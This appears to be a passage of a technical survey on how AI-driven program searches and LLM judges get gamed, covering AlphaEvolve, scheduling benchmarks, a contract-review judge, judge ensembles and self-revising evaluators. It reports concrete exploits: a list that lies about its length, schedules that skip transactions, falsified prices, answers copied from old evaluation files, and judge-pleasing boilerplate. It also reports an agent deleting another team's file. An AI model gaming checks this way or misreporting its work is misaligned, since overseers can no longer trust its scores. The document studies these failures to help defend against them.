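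Gaming of fitness functions is older than language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects many examples. In one, users of GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolution, tried to fix a sorting program by scoring each candidate on whether the numbers in its output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which was stored in a file. Many broken candidates suddenly got perfect scores because one candidate had deleted the file, and the evaluator gave full marks when it had nothing to compare against.

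### Mathematicians using AlphaEvolve

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a study by Google DeepMind, followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve on research problems of their own choice. They were faculty members and senior researchers at universities in the US and Europe, and some of them rarely wrote code. In three months they set up more than 2,300 experiments in combinatorics, geometry and probability. The study team interviewed them after three to four weeks of use, and analysed the experiment logs and a discussion channel they shared with the AlphaEvolve team.

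Each experiment needed a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluation function. AlphaEvolve can't change the evaluation function, but it writes the programs that produce the results being evaluated. One participant reported a candidate that defined its own type of list and "updated the meaning of length". This works because a Python object's own code can determine the length that other code receives. A list with three elements can therefore return a length of a thousand, which would win any search for the largest collection. An evaluator can prevent this by counting the elements itself.

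The study does not name the problem or describe how the participant discovered the trick. Participants generally judged progress from the score curve and pictures of the constructions, because the programs were often more than a thousand lines long. One said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating".

The AlphaEvolve team encountered many common loopholes during development and listed them in a prompt for a *critique agent*. This language model reviews the experiment's setup before the search begins and points out likely flaws. At this stage, the user can also run the starting program in a small test and inspect its scores and pictures. Participants found the agent helpful, but gaming was still common during the searches.

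This is because the critique agent compares a new evaluator with known tricks, so a search can still succeed with an unfamiliar one. The agent also runs before the search, when it can test only the starting program, and the search may then write tens of thousands more. The study gives no figures for how many loopholes the agent caught or missed, and describes the evidence for such tools as limited. Participants often relied on the slower method of starting an exploratory search, watching what it did, changing the evaluator and starting again.

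Changing the evaluator could involve a compromise. One participant wanted to slice a set of edges with as few flat cuts as possible, but the search made little progress because only complete solutions earned credit. Partial credit would guide the search, but the participant objected that a 99% solution to this kind of problem can be very different from a complete one. The team suggested a high penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions while complete ones still ranked first.

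### A benchmark that accepts unfinished schedules

An evaluator can also omit a requirement that seemed too obvious to check. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, compared three search methods on public benchmark tasks to find out whether it is better to run many searches or a few long ones. One task asks for a program that puts transactions, such as updates to a database, in an order that lets them all finish quickly. There are three workloads of 100 transactions each, and the score is

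1,000,000 / (1 + total finishing time).

The evaluator checks that a schedule is consistent with the transactions it contains, but not that it contains all of them. The three methods used this gap to different degrees:

| Search method | Transactions scheduled by its best program | Finishing time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 300 of 300 | 227 | 4,386 |
| OpenEvolve | about 255 of 300 | about 200 | 4,973 |
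| AdaEvolve | 3 of 300 | 46 | 21,277 |

Programs scored higher by doing less work. AdaEvolve's winner scheduled only one of the 100 transactions in each workload. Its score was about four times the best previous result, which revealed the flaw. OpenEvolve's winner scored only 13% higher than the legitimate program, so it would have been much harder to spot from the score alone.

Oved and colleagues ran each method 40 times, and two of AdaEvolve's runs ended with the extreme exploit. At that rate, a study would have a 5% chance of producing it in one run and about a 14% chance in three. A rare exploit can also distort an average. AdaEvolve averaged 4,766 over the 40 runs, compared with 4,255 for EvoX. Without its top program, AdaEvolve's average falls to about 4,340, so one invalid schedule accounts for most of its lead over EvoX.

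Oved and colleagues left the invalid programs in their rankings so that the results stayed comparable with earlier work. For a follow-up, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), they checked the best program from each run on all five tasks, and reran a program if the logs did not show how much of the task it had done.

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
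|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Schedules with missing transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Sending data across a network cheaply | Plans that delivered nothing | 2 of 113 |
| Sending data across a network cheaply | Plans that misreported their own price | 2 of 113 |
| Running language models on servers | Programs that answered 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Two geometry problems | No invalid solutions found | 0 of 120 for each |

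The false prices resemble the list that misreported its length. The evaluator calculated the cost of a plan from network data that the candidate program supplied, not from the network in the task. Rerunning the program gave the same false price, so the researchers had to compare the program's data with the original network. The geometry evaluators check the submitted solution themselves, which is probably why this did not happen with them.

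Selection then made the exploits more common. In the worst run on transaction scheduling, the 69 highest-ranked programs all used the same exploit. The exploit also changed the study's conclusion about that task. With the same number of tokens, AdaEvolve had seemed to score 5.06 times as high as independent sampling, in which the model writes each program from scratch. When Oved and colleagues counted only complete schedules, the ratio was 1.02.

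The first set of runs used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to write the programs. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote them instead, none of the 118 best scheduling programs that were checked left out a transaction, though three of the best network plans still misreported their price. The number of exploits therefore depends on which model writes the programs as well as on the evaluator.

### A prompt change that matched the judge's vocabulary

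The prompt change mentioned at the start raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% but left the precision in identifying defects unchanged. It comes from a system that reviews contracts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such systems in production. A language model repeatedly rewrote a reviewing agent's prompt, and the system kept changes that did not lower the measured pass rate.

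The agent was supposed to find clauses that break the rules, quote the faulty passage and explain the fault. A judge scored the explanation by comparing it with one from a human reviewer. The judge gave too much weight to certain standard terms, and the search found a prompt that made the agent begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of them.

Wahi does not give the precision figures or explain how the problem was found. The two pass rates also call for caution. If they come from one of the compliance suites, in which a judge compared explanations in this way, they must be based on different numbers of cases. Those suites had fewer than 20 cases each, so 23.1% can only mean 3 of 13, and 80.0% of 13 is not a whole number.

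Some of the original failures may also have been the judge's mistakes. In another example from the same systems, the agent and the human reviewer agreed that a clause was invalid but explained the fault differently, and the judge failed the agent for not using the expected phrase. A prompt that supplies such phrases would correct some of these mistakes. The jump to 80.0% is therefore good evidence that the judge rewarded vocabulary, but it does not show that every new pass was wrong.

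The same production work also found gaming that did not depend on a judge's preferences. In early tests, agents had access to their working folders, which still contained results from previous evaluations, and they copied the expected answers from those files. Their pass rate on a suite of 47 contract cases was 100%, but it fell to 68.1% once they had no file access and the old results were gone.

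A faulty test case exposed the copying. Its answer key required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. No honest analysis would do that, so a perfect score indicated that the agents had seen the key. Wahi later added impossible cases like this on purpose.

Another search was meant to bring a judge's ratings of code closer to reference ratings. It replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped returning usable ratings. The surrounding program then filled in a default of 3 out of 5 for every quality. These default scores were closer to the reference ratings than the judge's own scattered ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the placeholder scored best. A person found the fault during an audit.

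### Loopholes in code and in a judge's taste

Most of these failures involved ordinary code, so calculating a score exactly does not prevent gaming, though it does make gaming easier to confirm. Anyone can count the transactions in AdaEvolve's winning schedule and find 3 instead of 300. A check that every transaction appears will reject all such schedules from then on, and researchers can run it on stored candidates to see which earlier results are still valid.

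The contract judge's preference for certain words is harder to recognise as a flaw. A lawyer might reasonably like explanations that use standard terms, so the new text is not wrong in itself. Only a separate measure, the agent's precision, showed that the work had not improved. Banning the fixed passage would stop that wording but might not solve the problem, because the judge would still give higher scores to explanations with those terms, and the search could put them elsewhere in the text.

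Closing loopholes in code can still take a lot of work, as a participant in the AlphaEvolve study complained, and each repair may cover only one trick. Some repairs are broader. Removing the agents' file access blocked every way of reading the old results from disk, whereas a list of forbidden commands would have blocked only the commands someone had thought of. Likewise, if an evaluator calculates lengths and prices from its own data, its designers don't have to anticipate how a candidate might misreport them.

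### Why case reports cannot give a rate

These reports show that gaming happens in ordinary use and can take the form of skipped work, false data, copied answers or favoured wording, but they can't show how often it happens. The AlphaEvolve study calls gaming frequent but does not count the affected experiments. Wahi warns against inferring frequencies from the failures in the report, because nobody searched for them systematically.

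People also report only the gaming they notice. They are likely to inspect a schedule that is four times better than any other, but may accept one that is 13% better as progress. Wahi's automatic checks recorded 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 rounds of prompt revision, but none of the recorded types covers the change in vocabulary, which raised the pass rate without breaking a formal rule.

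Larger collections have the same difficulty. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 reports of AI agents misbehaving. A language model labelled 217 of them, or 6.0%, as reward hacking. That percentage is a share of published complaints, which the site describes as unverified, and nobody knows how many uses of AI agents went without a complaint. NIST, the US standards agency, used a detection tool to look for cheating in old records of agent tests, and had people confirm each successful case that it reported. The tool may have missed others, so NIST presents its figures as what the tool found.

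Measuring how often agents cheat requires a fixed set of tasks and a count of all attempts. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rates for Google's models alone differ by a factor of almost eight.

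These rates do not carry over directly to search. Gray Swan tests agents on single tasks, without selecting the highest-scoring attempts. Its definition of cheating is also broader than evaluator gaming. In an example Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using.

The differences between models still matter when choosing one to write candidates, but a low cheating rate gives limited protection in a long search because large pools turn up rare exploits. Even at 0.8%, a pool of 100 independent candidates would more likely than not contain at least one that cheated.

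## Ensembles of judges as a safeguard

An *ensemble* is a group of judges whose scores the search combines. A candidate that exploits one judge should get ordinary scores from the others and lose to better work. The contract-reviewing agent, for example, raised its pass rate by using standard terms that its judge overvalued. If five judges had scored its explanations and only one had overvalued those terms, the trick would have raised the average score by a fifth as much.

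The protection an ensemble gives depends on its judges making different mistakes. Averaging their scores does not remove a *shared error*, which is an error that all of them make on the same candidate.

### Ways of combining scores

The simplest rule takes the mean of the judges' scores. A more cautious rule takes the minimum, so the harshest judge decides. Another subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

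score = mean − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean, and the user chooses λ. Judges can also vote on whether a candidate passes. Four story openings with invented scores show what each rule costs. Here λ is 0.5, and a score of at least 7 counts as a vote:

| Opening | Target quality | Judges' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean with penalty | Votes |
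|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: solid | 7 | 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 | 7 | 7.0 | 3 |
| B: exploits one judge | 6 | 10, 6, 6 | 7.3 | 6 | 5.6 | 1 |
| C: bold, and one judge misreads it | 9 | 9, 9, 5 | 7.7 | 5 | 5.9 | 2 |
| D: exploits all three judges | 3 | 9, 9, 9 | 9.0 | 9 | 9.0 | 3 |

The mean puts B above A, because one large overestimate outweighs two accurate scores. The minimum corrects this but puts C last, although C is the best opening, because a single judge's misreading determines its score. The penalty also lowers C's score, since it is the same whether judges disagree over bold work or over an exploit. Voting limits the influence of any one judge but doesn't measure how much better one candidate is than another, so many finalists will tie. D comes first or ties for first under every rule.

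Every rule also requires a call to each judge for each candidate, and most need the judges to use the same scale. If one judge gives marks between 3 and 6 and the others between 6 and 9, the minimum is always the first judge's score. Afrin and Shihab put the judges on a common scale by subtracting each judge's average score and dividing by the spread of its scores, both measured on separate examples.

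### Experiments with reward models

The early tests of ensembles used reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model as the truth, as Gao and colleagues had done. They trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds. In one version they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among people.

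They then selected the best of up to 12,500 answers. The gold score never turned downward with the minimum or the penalty, but it did with the mean when the labels were noisy. The ensembles' final scores were about 30% higher than the average single reward model's with clean labels, and up to 75% higher with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the penalty reduced over-optimisation, but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty on divergence from the starting model. Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well.

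Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using comparisons made by people. They pretrained five language models that differed only in the random seed, which also determined each model's sample of training text. They fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. But when used to choose the best of 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different answers more than half the time.

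Ensembles were more useful when their reward models had different pretraining. On Reddit posts, summaries selected by a single reward model beat unselected ones 85.3% of the time on average. The rate was 87.3% for five reward models with the same pretraining and 90% for five with different pretraining. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged these comparisons, but varied pretraining also did better on this task when a separate language model was the judge. The rule for combining scores made little difference, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

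Training against the ensembles still produced exploits that every member rewarded. The share of assistant answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the human comparisons to about half. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers. Optimisation pushes answers far from the members' training data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members make the same mistakes on such answers, even though they disagree about borderline answers like those in the data.

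Adding members to an ensemble can't remove a bias they share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a growing ensemble converges to what its members' average reward favours, including any such bias. A more efficient design doesn't solve this either. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one reward model with three output layers performed about as well as three separate models and used less compute, but its three outputs share the same pretraining.

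### The effective number of judges

The correlation between judges' errors determines how much an ensemble helps. Suppose each of J judges has an error with variance σ², and the correlation between two judges' errors averages ρ. The variance of the summed errors contains σ² once for each judge and ρσ² once for each of the J(J − 1) ordered pairs of judges. Dividing the sum by J to get the mean divides its variance by J²:

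variance of the mean error = (Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²) / J² = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

As the number of judges J grows, 1/J shrinks towards zero, but ρ(J − 1)/J grows towards ρ. If ρ is positive, the variance therefore never falls below ρσ².

The mean of J independent judges has an error variance of σ²/J. A correlated panel is therefore worth as many independent judges as

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

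| Correlation ρ | 2 judges | 5 judges | 50 judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 50 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 4.63 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.43 | 1.92 | 2.43 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.64 | 1.67 |

At a correlation of 0.6, five judges are equivalent to 1.47 independent judges, fifty are equivalent to 1.64, and no number is equivalent to more than 1.67. If errors are normally distributed, five such judges can score about 870 candidates with the same bound on the winner's overstatement, √(2v log K), as one judge scoring 100, while five independent judges could score ten billion.

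The formula describes typical errors, but Afrin and Shihab warn that it guarantees nothing about rare, extreme ones. Two judges whose errors are nearly unrelated on ordinary stories may still both overrate a story that contains a glowing review of itself.

### Why disagreement misses shared error

It is tempting to treat disagreement among judges as a warning and agreement as reassurance. Afrin and Shihab show why this fails. Split each judge's error into a shared part c, which is the same for all judges, and an individual part u, which is independent of c and of the other judges' parts. If the judges are otherwise alike, then

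variance of the mean error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J, and

average disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

Error that all the judges share does not add to their disagreement, because it moves every score by the same amount. Suppose two panels each have five judges, and each judge's error has a variance of 1. In the first panel, 0.9 of that variance is shared, so the disagreement is only 0.08 but the variance of the mean error is 0.92. In the second, 0.1 is shared, so the disagreement is 0.72 but the variance of the mean error is only 0.28, which makes the first panel much easier to exploit even though it looks more reliable.

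No statistic calculated from the judges' scores alone can detect an error that all the judges share. If every judge gives a story an 8, the story may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 4 and every judge may have overrated it by 4 points. The scores are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence or a further assumption about the errors.

Some errors that judges share can be detected without knowing the right answer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) pairs each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, because each has accepted the false one. In tests on open models, after correcting for their tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted. It missed the rest because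 at least one model had accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks the same as a correct answer. An evaluator for patient leaflets could use the same check by asking separately whether a leaflet is safe for someone with kidney disease and whether it is unsafe for them.

### A stronger judge as the reference

Researchers often treat a single stronger judge's scores as the truth and measure other judges' errors against them. But the stronger judge also makes errors, and each one shifts the measured errors of every judge on the panel by the same amount. Afrin and Shihab prove that if the stronger judge's errors are independent of the panel judges' errors and have variance τ², the measured variance of the panel's mean error is too high by exactly τ². This extra variance looks like an error that all the judges share.

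In a simulation of four judges, the true variance of the panel's average error was 0.625. A reference with an error variance of 1 raised the estimate to 1.63. The apparent effective number of judges would fall from 1.6 to 1.23, although the panel had not changed. If the reference instead overrates the same stories as the panel, subtracting its scores from the panel's cancels the shared error, and the panel looks safer than it is.

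Afrin and Shihab's remedy uses two references. It measures the judges' errors against each one and calculates the covariance between the two sets of measurements, so that the references' own errors cancel on average. In the simulation, the estimates then stayed between 0.621 and 0.623. The remedy works only if the references' errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors, which rules out using two similar language models. They consider this condition most credible when the references work differently, such as an exact answer check and a judge outside the panel.

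### Audits of real ensembles

Afrin and Shihab also tested a panel of reward models from three families. Two small language models each wrote 32 answers to each of 200 prompts, and the panel chose one answer per prompt. A reward model from a fourth family served as the reference.

| Measure | SmolLM2 answers: 1 judge | SmolLM2 answers: 4 judges | Qwen answers: 1 judge | Qwen answers: 4 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
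| Effective number of judges | 1.00 | 1.56 | 1.00 | 1.49 |
| Overstatement of the winner | 1.19 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| Quality lost compared with the best answer | 1.80 | 1.62 | 1.72 | 1.45 |

The four judges were worth only about one and a half independent judges. They reduced the overstatement by 33% and 46%, but the loss of quality by only 10% and 16%. An ensemble may therefore improve the accuracy of the winning score more than the quality of the winner. The audit tested only one four-judge panel, so some of the improvement may come from the particular judges. Noise in the reference may also have made the estimate of one and a half too low.

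School maths problems avoid the second difficulty, because a program can check the answers. For 44 of 120 test problems, at least one of 32 answers was correct. The mean of five judges picked a correct answer for only 12 of those 44 problems, and the minimum and the disagreement penalty each picked one for 13. The single judge that had done best on separate problems picked one for 9. These differences are too small to show which rule is best, but the five-judge panels beat the average single judge by a small but statistically significant 2.8 percentage points.

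Another audit compared two possible reference judges. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to prefer opposite answers. The estimated loss of quality on the open-ended prompts was 4.0 with one reference and 7.3 with the other. For stories and product concepts, the result of an audit with a single reference model may therefore depend more on the reference than on the panel.

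### Correlated errors across model families

Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes, contrary to what developers often hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Replacing every judge with a stronger model may therefore reduce errors but make the remaining ones more alike across judges.

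*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much correlated errors weaken a panel of nine judges from seven model families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct label was the majority of 100 human answers. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94% by majority vote, but the panel reached 72.0%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

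Two judges from the same model family were only slightly more correlated, at about 0.44, than judges from different families, which averaged 0.39. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Weighting the judges by their accuracy hardly helped, even though the weights were calculated from the correct labels.

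The panel rarely beat its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same with 15 models on legal questions, where models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time:

| Task | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another, main dataset | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same task, second dataset | 77.7% | 84.2% |
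| Choosing the more plausible explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The comparison somewhat favours the single model, because a user needs correct labels to find out which model is the best judge. These tests also used fixed questions, whereas a search that optimises against one judge would have many more chances to exploit that judge's particular weaknesses. In the maths audit of Afrin and Shihab, the best single judge overstated its winners more than the panel did. The table therefore gives good reason to choose judges carefully, but little reason to use only one.

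Correlations can be even higher when models give numerical answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to 1.18 independent forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because surprising events make every forecaster wrong, but the paper cites typical values of only 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

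The newest measurements, by Gorbett and colleagues, explain why even a real gain in diversity may achieve little. They had 15 open models from five families judge whether claims were true. If two judges each accept a share p of false claims, the share that both accept is

p² + ρ × p(1 − p).

If two judges each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while lowering each judge's error rate to 15% instead reduces it to 6.8%. In the experiment, the researchers used two methods to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With the first method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.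 The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from the same family.

None of these correlations comes from judging stories or product concepts, which have no list of correct answers. Shared errors occur there too, since judges from three companies all praised the pitch for a banned tutoring business. Song and colleagues found that a shared rubric is one likely source of agreement. When each judge wrote its own rubric, the average correlation between their scores was only 0.22 for texts by one model and 0.25 for texts by another. Giving the judges the same five dimension names, with no further criteria, raised these correlations to 0.54 and 0.70. The study had no human ratings, so the higher agreement could reflect either better judgement or a narrower view of quality.

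### Panels worth building

Using different model families is a sensible starting point, since it lowers the correlation between judges' errors at least a little and reduces the advantage of any one family's style. Three to five judges are usually enough. Kohli found that five judges provided 90% of the effective votes of all nine. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of two other judges, even raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. The developer should therefore choose judges by their accuracy and error correlations on an anchor set from the task, rather than by who made them.

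The judges should also differ in what they look for. If they all apply the same rubric, they will all miss whatever it omits, even if different companies built them. This is why Mahmoud and colleagues' panel reversed its preference when it judged without the rubric. One judge could apply the rubric, another could compare whole answers without it, and a third could check the facts against outside sources.

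Program checks add more independence than another language model can, because a word count or a comparison with a dose table does not depend on how persuasive the text is. Two equally accurate evaluators with unrelated errors provide two independent votes, which is more than any number of judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.6. For hard requirements, a program check should be a veto, so that the judges cannot outvote it. The mean is a reasonable way to combine the judges' other scores, because no alternative has consistently beaten it. The minimum suits criteria where accepting a harmful candidate is much worse than rejecting a good one.

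The panel still needs to be checked against something outside itself, such as known answers or blind ratings by experts. A small set of these can be useful, but it cannot prove that a panel is safe. Afrin and Shihab derived a guarantee for the loss of quality from two references, but with 80 pairs of maths answers it was too loose to rule anything out. They estimate that a useful guarantee would take about 100,000 pairs. A small set is better used to check the candidates that all the judges rate highly, because there is no disagreement there to signal a problem.

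## Evaluators that are revised while the search runs

A search finds more of an evaluator's loopholes the longer it runs against that evaluator, and the descendants of a candidate that exploits a loophole inherit the exploit. A fixed evaluator can also stop separating good candidates from better ones. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) searched for programs that write scientific papers, using a fixed language-model reviewer as the evaluator. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 validation papers, so its verdicts no longer distinguished between candidates. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite problem early in training, when a weak model's answers all fail most of the rubric.

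Rubric Dropout hides random criteria, and RubricArmor repairs a rubric before training. Both make a rubric harder to exploit, but neither adapts to exploits that first appear during the search. Handling those exploits requires revising the evaluator as the candidates change.

An evaluator that is revised using the search's own winners can reinforce their accidental features. Suppose a story judge receives each round's winners as examples of good writing. If the first winners happen to end with a twist, the judge starts to score twists higher, the next winners have more of them, and eventually the judge may give a high score to any story with three twists. The scores would look good throughout, because the stories increasingly match what the judge rewards and nothing in the loop measures whether readers still like the stories.

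Scores from different evaluators are also hard to compare. A story that got an 8 from a lenient judge may be worse than one that got a 7 from the stricter judge that replaced it, so a search that compares the two scores directly can keep the worse one.

### Anchored replacement

The Red Queen Gödel Machine addresses both problems. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that doing so would help. The Red Queen hypothesis in biology is that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

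The system keeps an archive of workspaces. Each contains the code and prompts of a task agent (such as a paper writer), an evaluator (such as a reviewer) and a meta-agent, which edits the whole workspace to produce a new one. Writers and reviewers evolve side by side:

1. One frozen reviewer grades all the writers for a period called an epoch.
2. Meanwhile, other reviewers in the archive judge an anchor set of human-written papers with known accept or reject decisions.
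3. At the end of the epoch, the reviewer with the best anchor score takes over. In a tie, the current one stays.
4. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that the old reviewer influenced. It keeps the writers, their papers and any scores from other sources, such as program tests.
5. The machine-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted form an *adversarial pool*. Later reviewers earn credit for rejecting them.

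The anchor score is a cautious estimate of a reviewer's accuracy, the 5th percentile of a Beta distribution with parameters (1 + correct verdicts) and (1 + wrong verdicts). A reviewer that judges 9 of 10 papers correctly gets 0.64, while one that judges 85 of 100 correctly gets 0.78, so a short lucky run is not enough for a reviewer to take over.

Deleting scores takes extra computing time because the new reviewer must rescore old papers. The system limits this by doubling the interval between checkpoints and rescoring a workspace only when the search returns to it. Even if every checkpoint rescored everything, a search with B evaluations would need at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + B rescorings, which is less than 2B.

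With an adversarial pool, the replacement score becomes

½ × (share of good papers accepted) + ¼ × (share of bad papers rejected) + ¼ × (share of the pool rejected),

where the human decisions determine which papers count as good or bad. Suppose one reviewer accepts 90% of the good papers, rejects 80% of the bad ones and rejects 20% of the pool. Another manages 75%, 85% and 90%. Their scores are 0.70 and 0.81, so the second takes over, although its accuracy on a balanced set of human papers is only 80%, compared with 85% for the first.

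Iacob and colleagues prove that, without a pool, each replacement raises accuracy on the anchor set, provided every reviewer judges the whole set. If the accuracy estimates can be off by up to η, a new reviewer may be less accurate than the old one by at most 2η, because the system may have overrated the new one by η and underrated the old one by η.

This guarantee covers only the anchor set, and repeated use weakens it. If 50 challengers are all 80% accurate in general and each judges its own random sample of 100 papers, the best will appear about 89% accurate. This is the winner's curse again, with evaluators in place of candidates. Iacob and colleagues measured the final evaluators on separate examples.

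### Papers that only models have reviewed

For paper writing, the baseline was a similar search with a fixed evaluator. Each winning writer produced 100 papers, and four automatic reviewers judged them. The same reviewers also judged 100 human-written papers, half of which had been accepted in reality:

| Reviewer | Accuracy on human papers | Human papers accepted | Baseline writer's papers accepted | New writer's papers accepted |
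|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana prompt, from an earlier research system | 63% | 13% | 1% | 5% |
| Reviewer from an earlier self-improvement study | 73% | 25% | 12% | 40% |
| Reviewer from the baseline search | 88% | 45% | 64% | 86% |
| Reviewer selected with the adversarial pool | 80% | 32% | 10% | 31% |
| **Average acceptance** | | | **21.8%** | **40.5%** |

The new system used about five times as many tokens to find its best writer as the baseline did. With roughly equal token use, the new system's writer reached 38.8%, so the extra computing explains little of the lead. One of the four reviewers came from the same search as the new writer, but without that reviewer the figures are 25.7% for the baseline and 43.7% for the new system, a similar ratio.

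The larger weakness is that no person judged the papers. All four reviewers ran on GPT-5.5, which also wrote the papers, so their judgments probably share many errors. Their acceptance rates for the same papers ranged from 5% to 86%, so the average depends on which reviewers are included.

It is also unclear what would make a paper good in this task. The writers received a title and an abstract, and none of the listed improvements to the winning writer let it run experiments. It presumably invented any detailed results in its papers, so the acceptance rate mainly measures how convincing a paper looks.

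The comparison may not isolate the effect of revision either. The baseline's fixed evaluator was apparently the Sakana prompt, which accepted only 1% of the winning baseline papers. A search gets little guidance when almost all its candidates fail, so a less strict fixed reviewer might have narrowed the gap.

The result on bias is more informative. The baseline's reviewer was the most accurate on human papers, but it accepted machine-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. The reviewer selected with the adversarial pool accepted 32% of the human papers and 29% to 31% of those by the new system's writers. It was four points less accurate than the reviewer it replaced.

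Equal acceptance rates would show equal treatment only if the two groups of papers were equally good, which nobody measured. The pool also counts each of the old reviewer's acceptances of machine-written papers as a mistake, though nobody checked. A reviewer could do well on the pool just by recognising a machine's style. The selected reviewer's prompt does include more relevant standards, since it requires evidence and warns against being "swayed by fluent writing alone". An adversarial pool would be safer if people labelled a sample of it first.

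### Proofs and programs with outside checks

For olympiad mathematics, the anchor set consisted of proofs with human grades. The evolved prover scored an average of 4.33 out of 7 on 20 problems, compared with 3.73 for the fixed-evaluator search and 4.07 for a hand-designed pipeline. One of the three graders had evolved alongside the prover. Without that grader, the evolved prover scored 4.03 and the hand-designed pipeline 4.08.

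The share of proofs that got full marks shows how much this grader mattered:

| Prover | Standard grader | Grader from the baseline search | Grader evolved with the new prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed pipeline | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Fixed-evaluator search | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| New system | 40% | 45% | 60% |

The graders agreed on the two rival provers, but the new prover got full marks on only three or four more proofs from its own evolved grader than from the others. This could mean that the evolved grader correctly gives full marks to sound proofs that the others mark down, but the same gap would be expected if the prover had adapted to the grader's errors.

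The grader did well on human-graded proofs. In an ablation on 548 of them, its grades exactly matched the human grades 67.3% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a control that kept the search's evaluator fixed. The proofs covered only 20 problems, so this difference is well within the margin of error.

In programming, hidden tests determine whether a solution works. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the new system's coder passed 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%) and the baseline's passed 21 (75.0%). On the Polyglot benchmark, they passed 119 and 116 out of 166. These results are much more trustworthy than the paper acceptances because of the tests, but each method ran only one search per benchmark, and differences this small could be due to chance.

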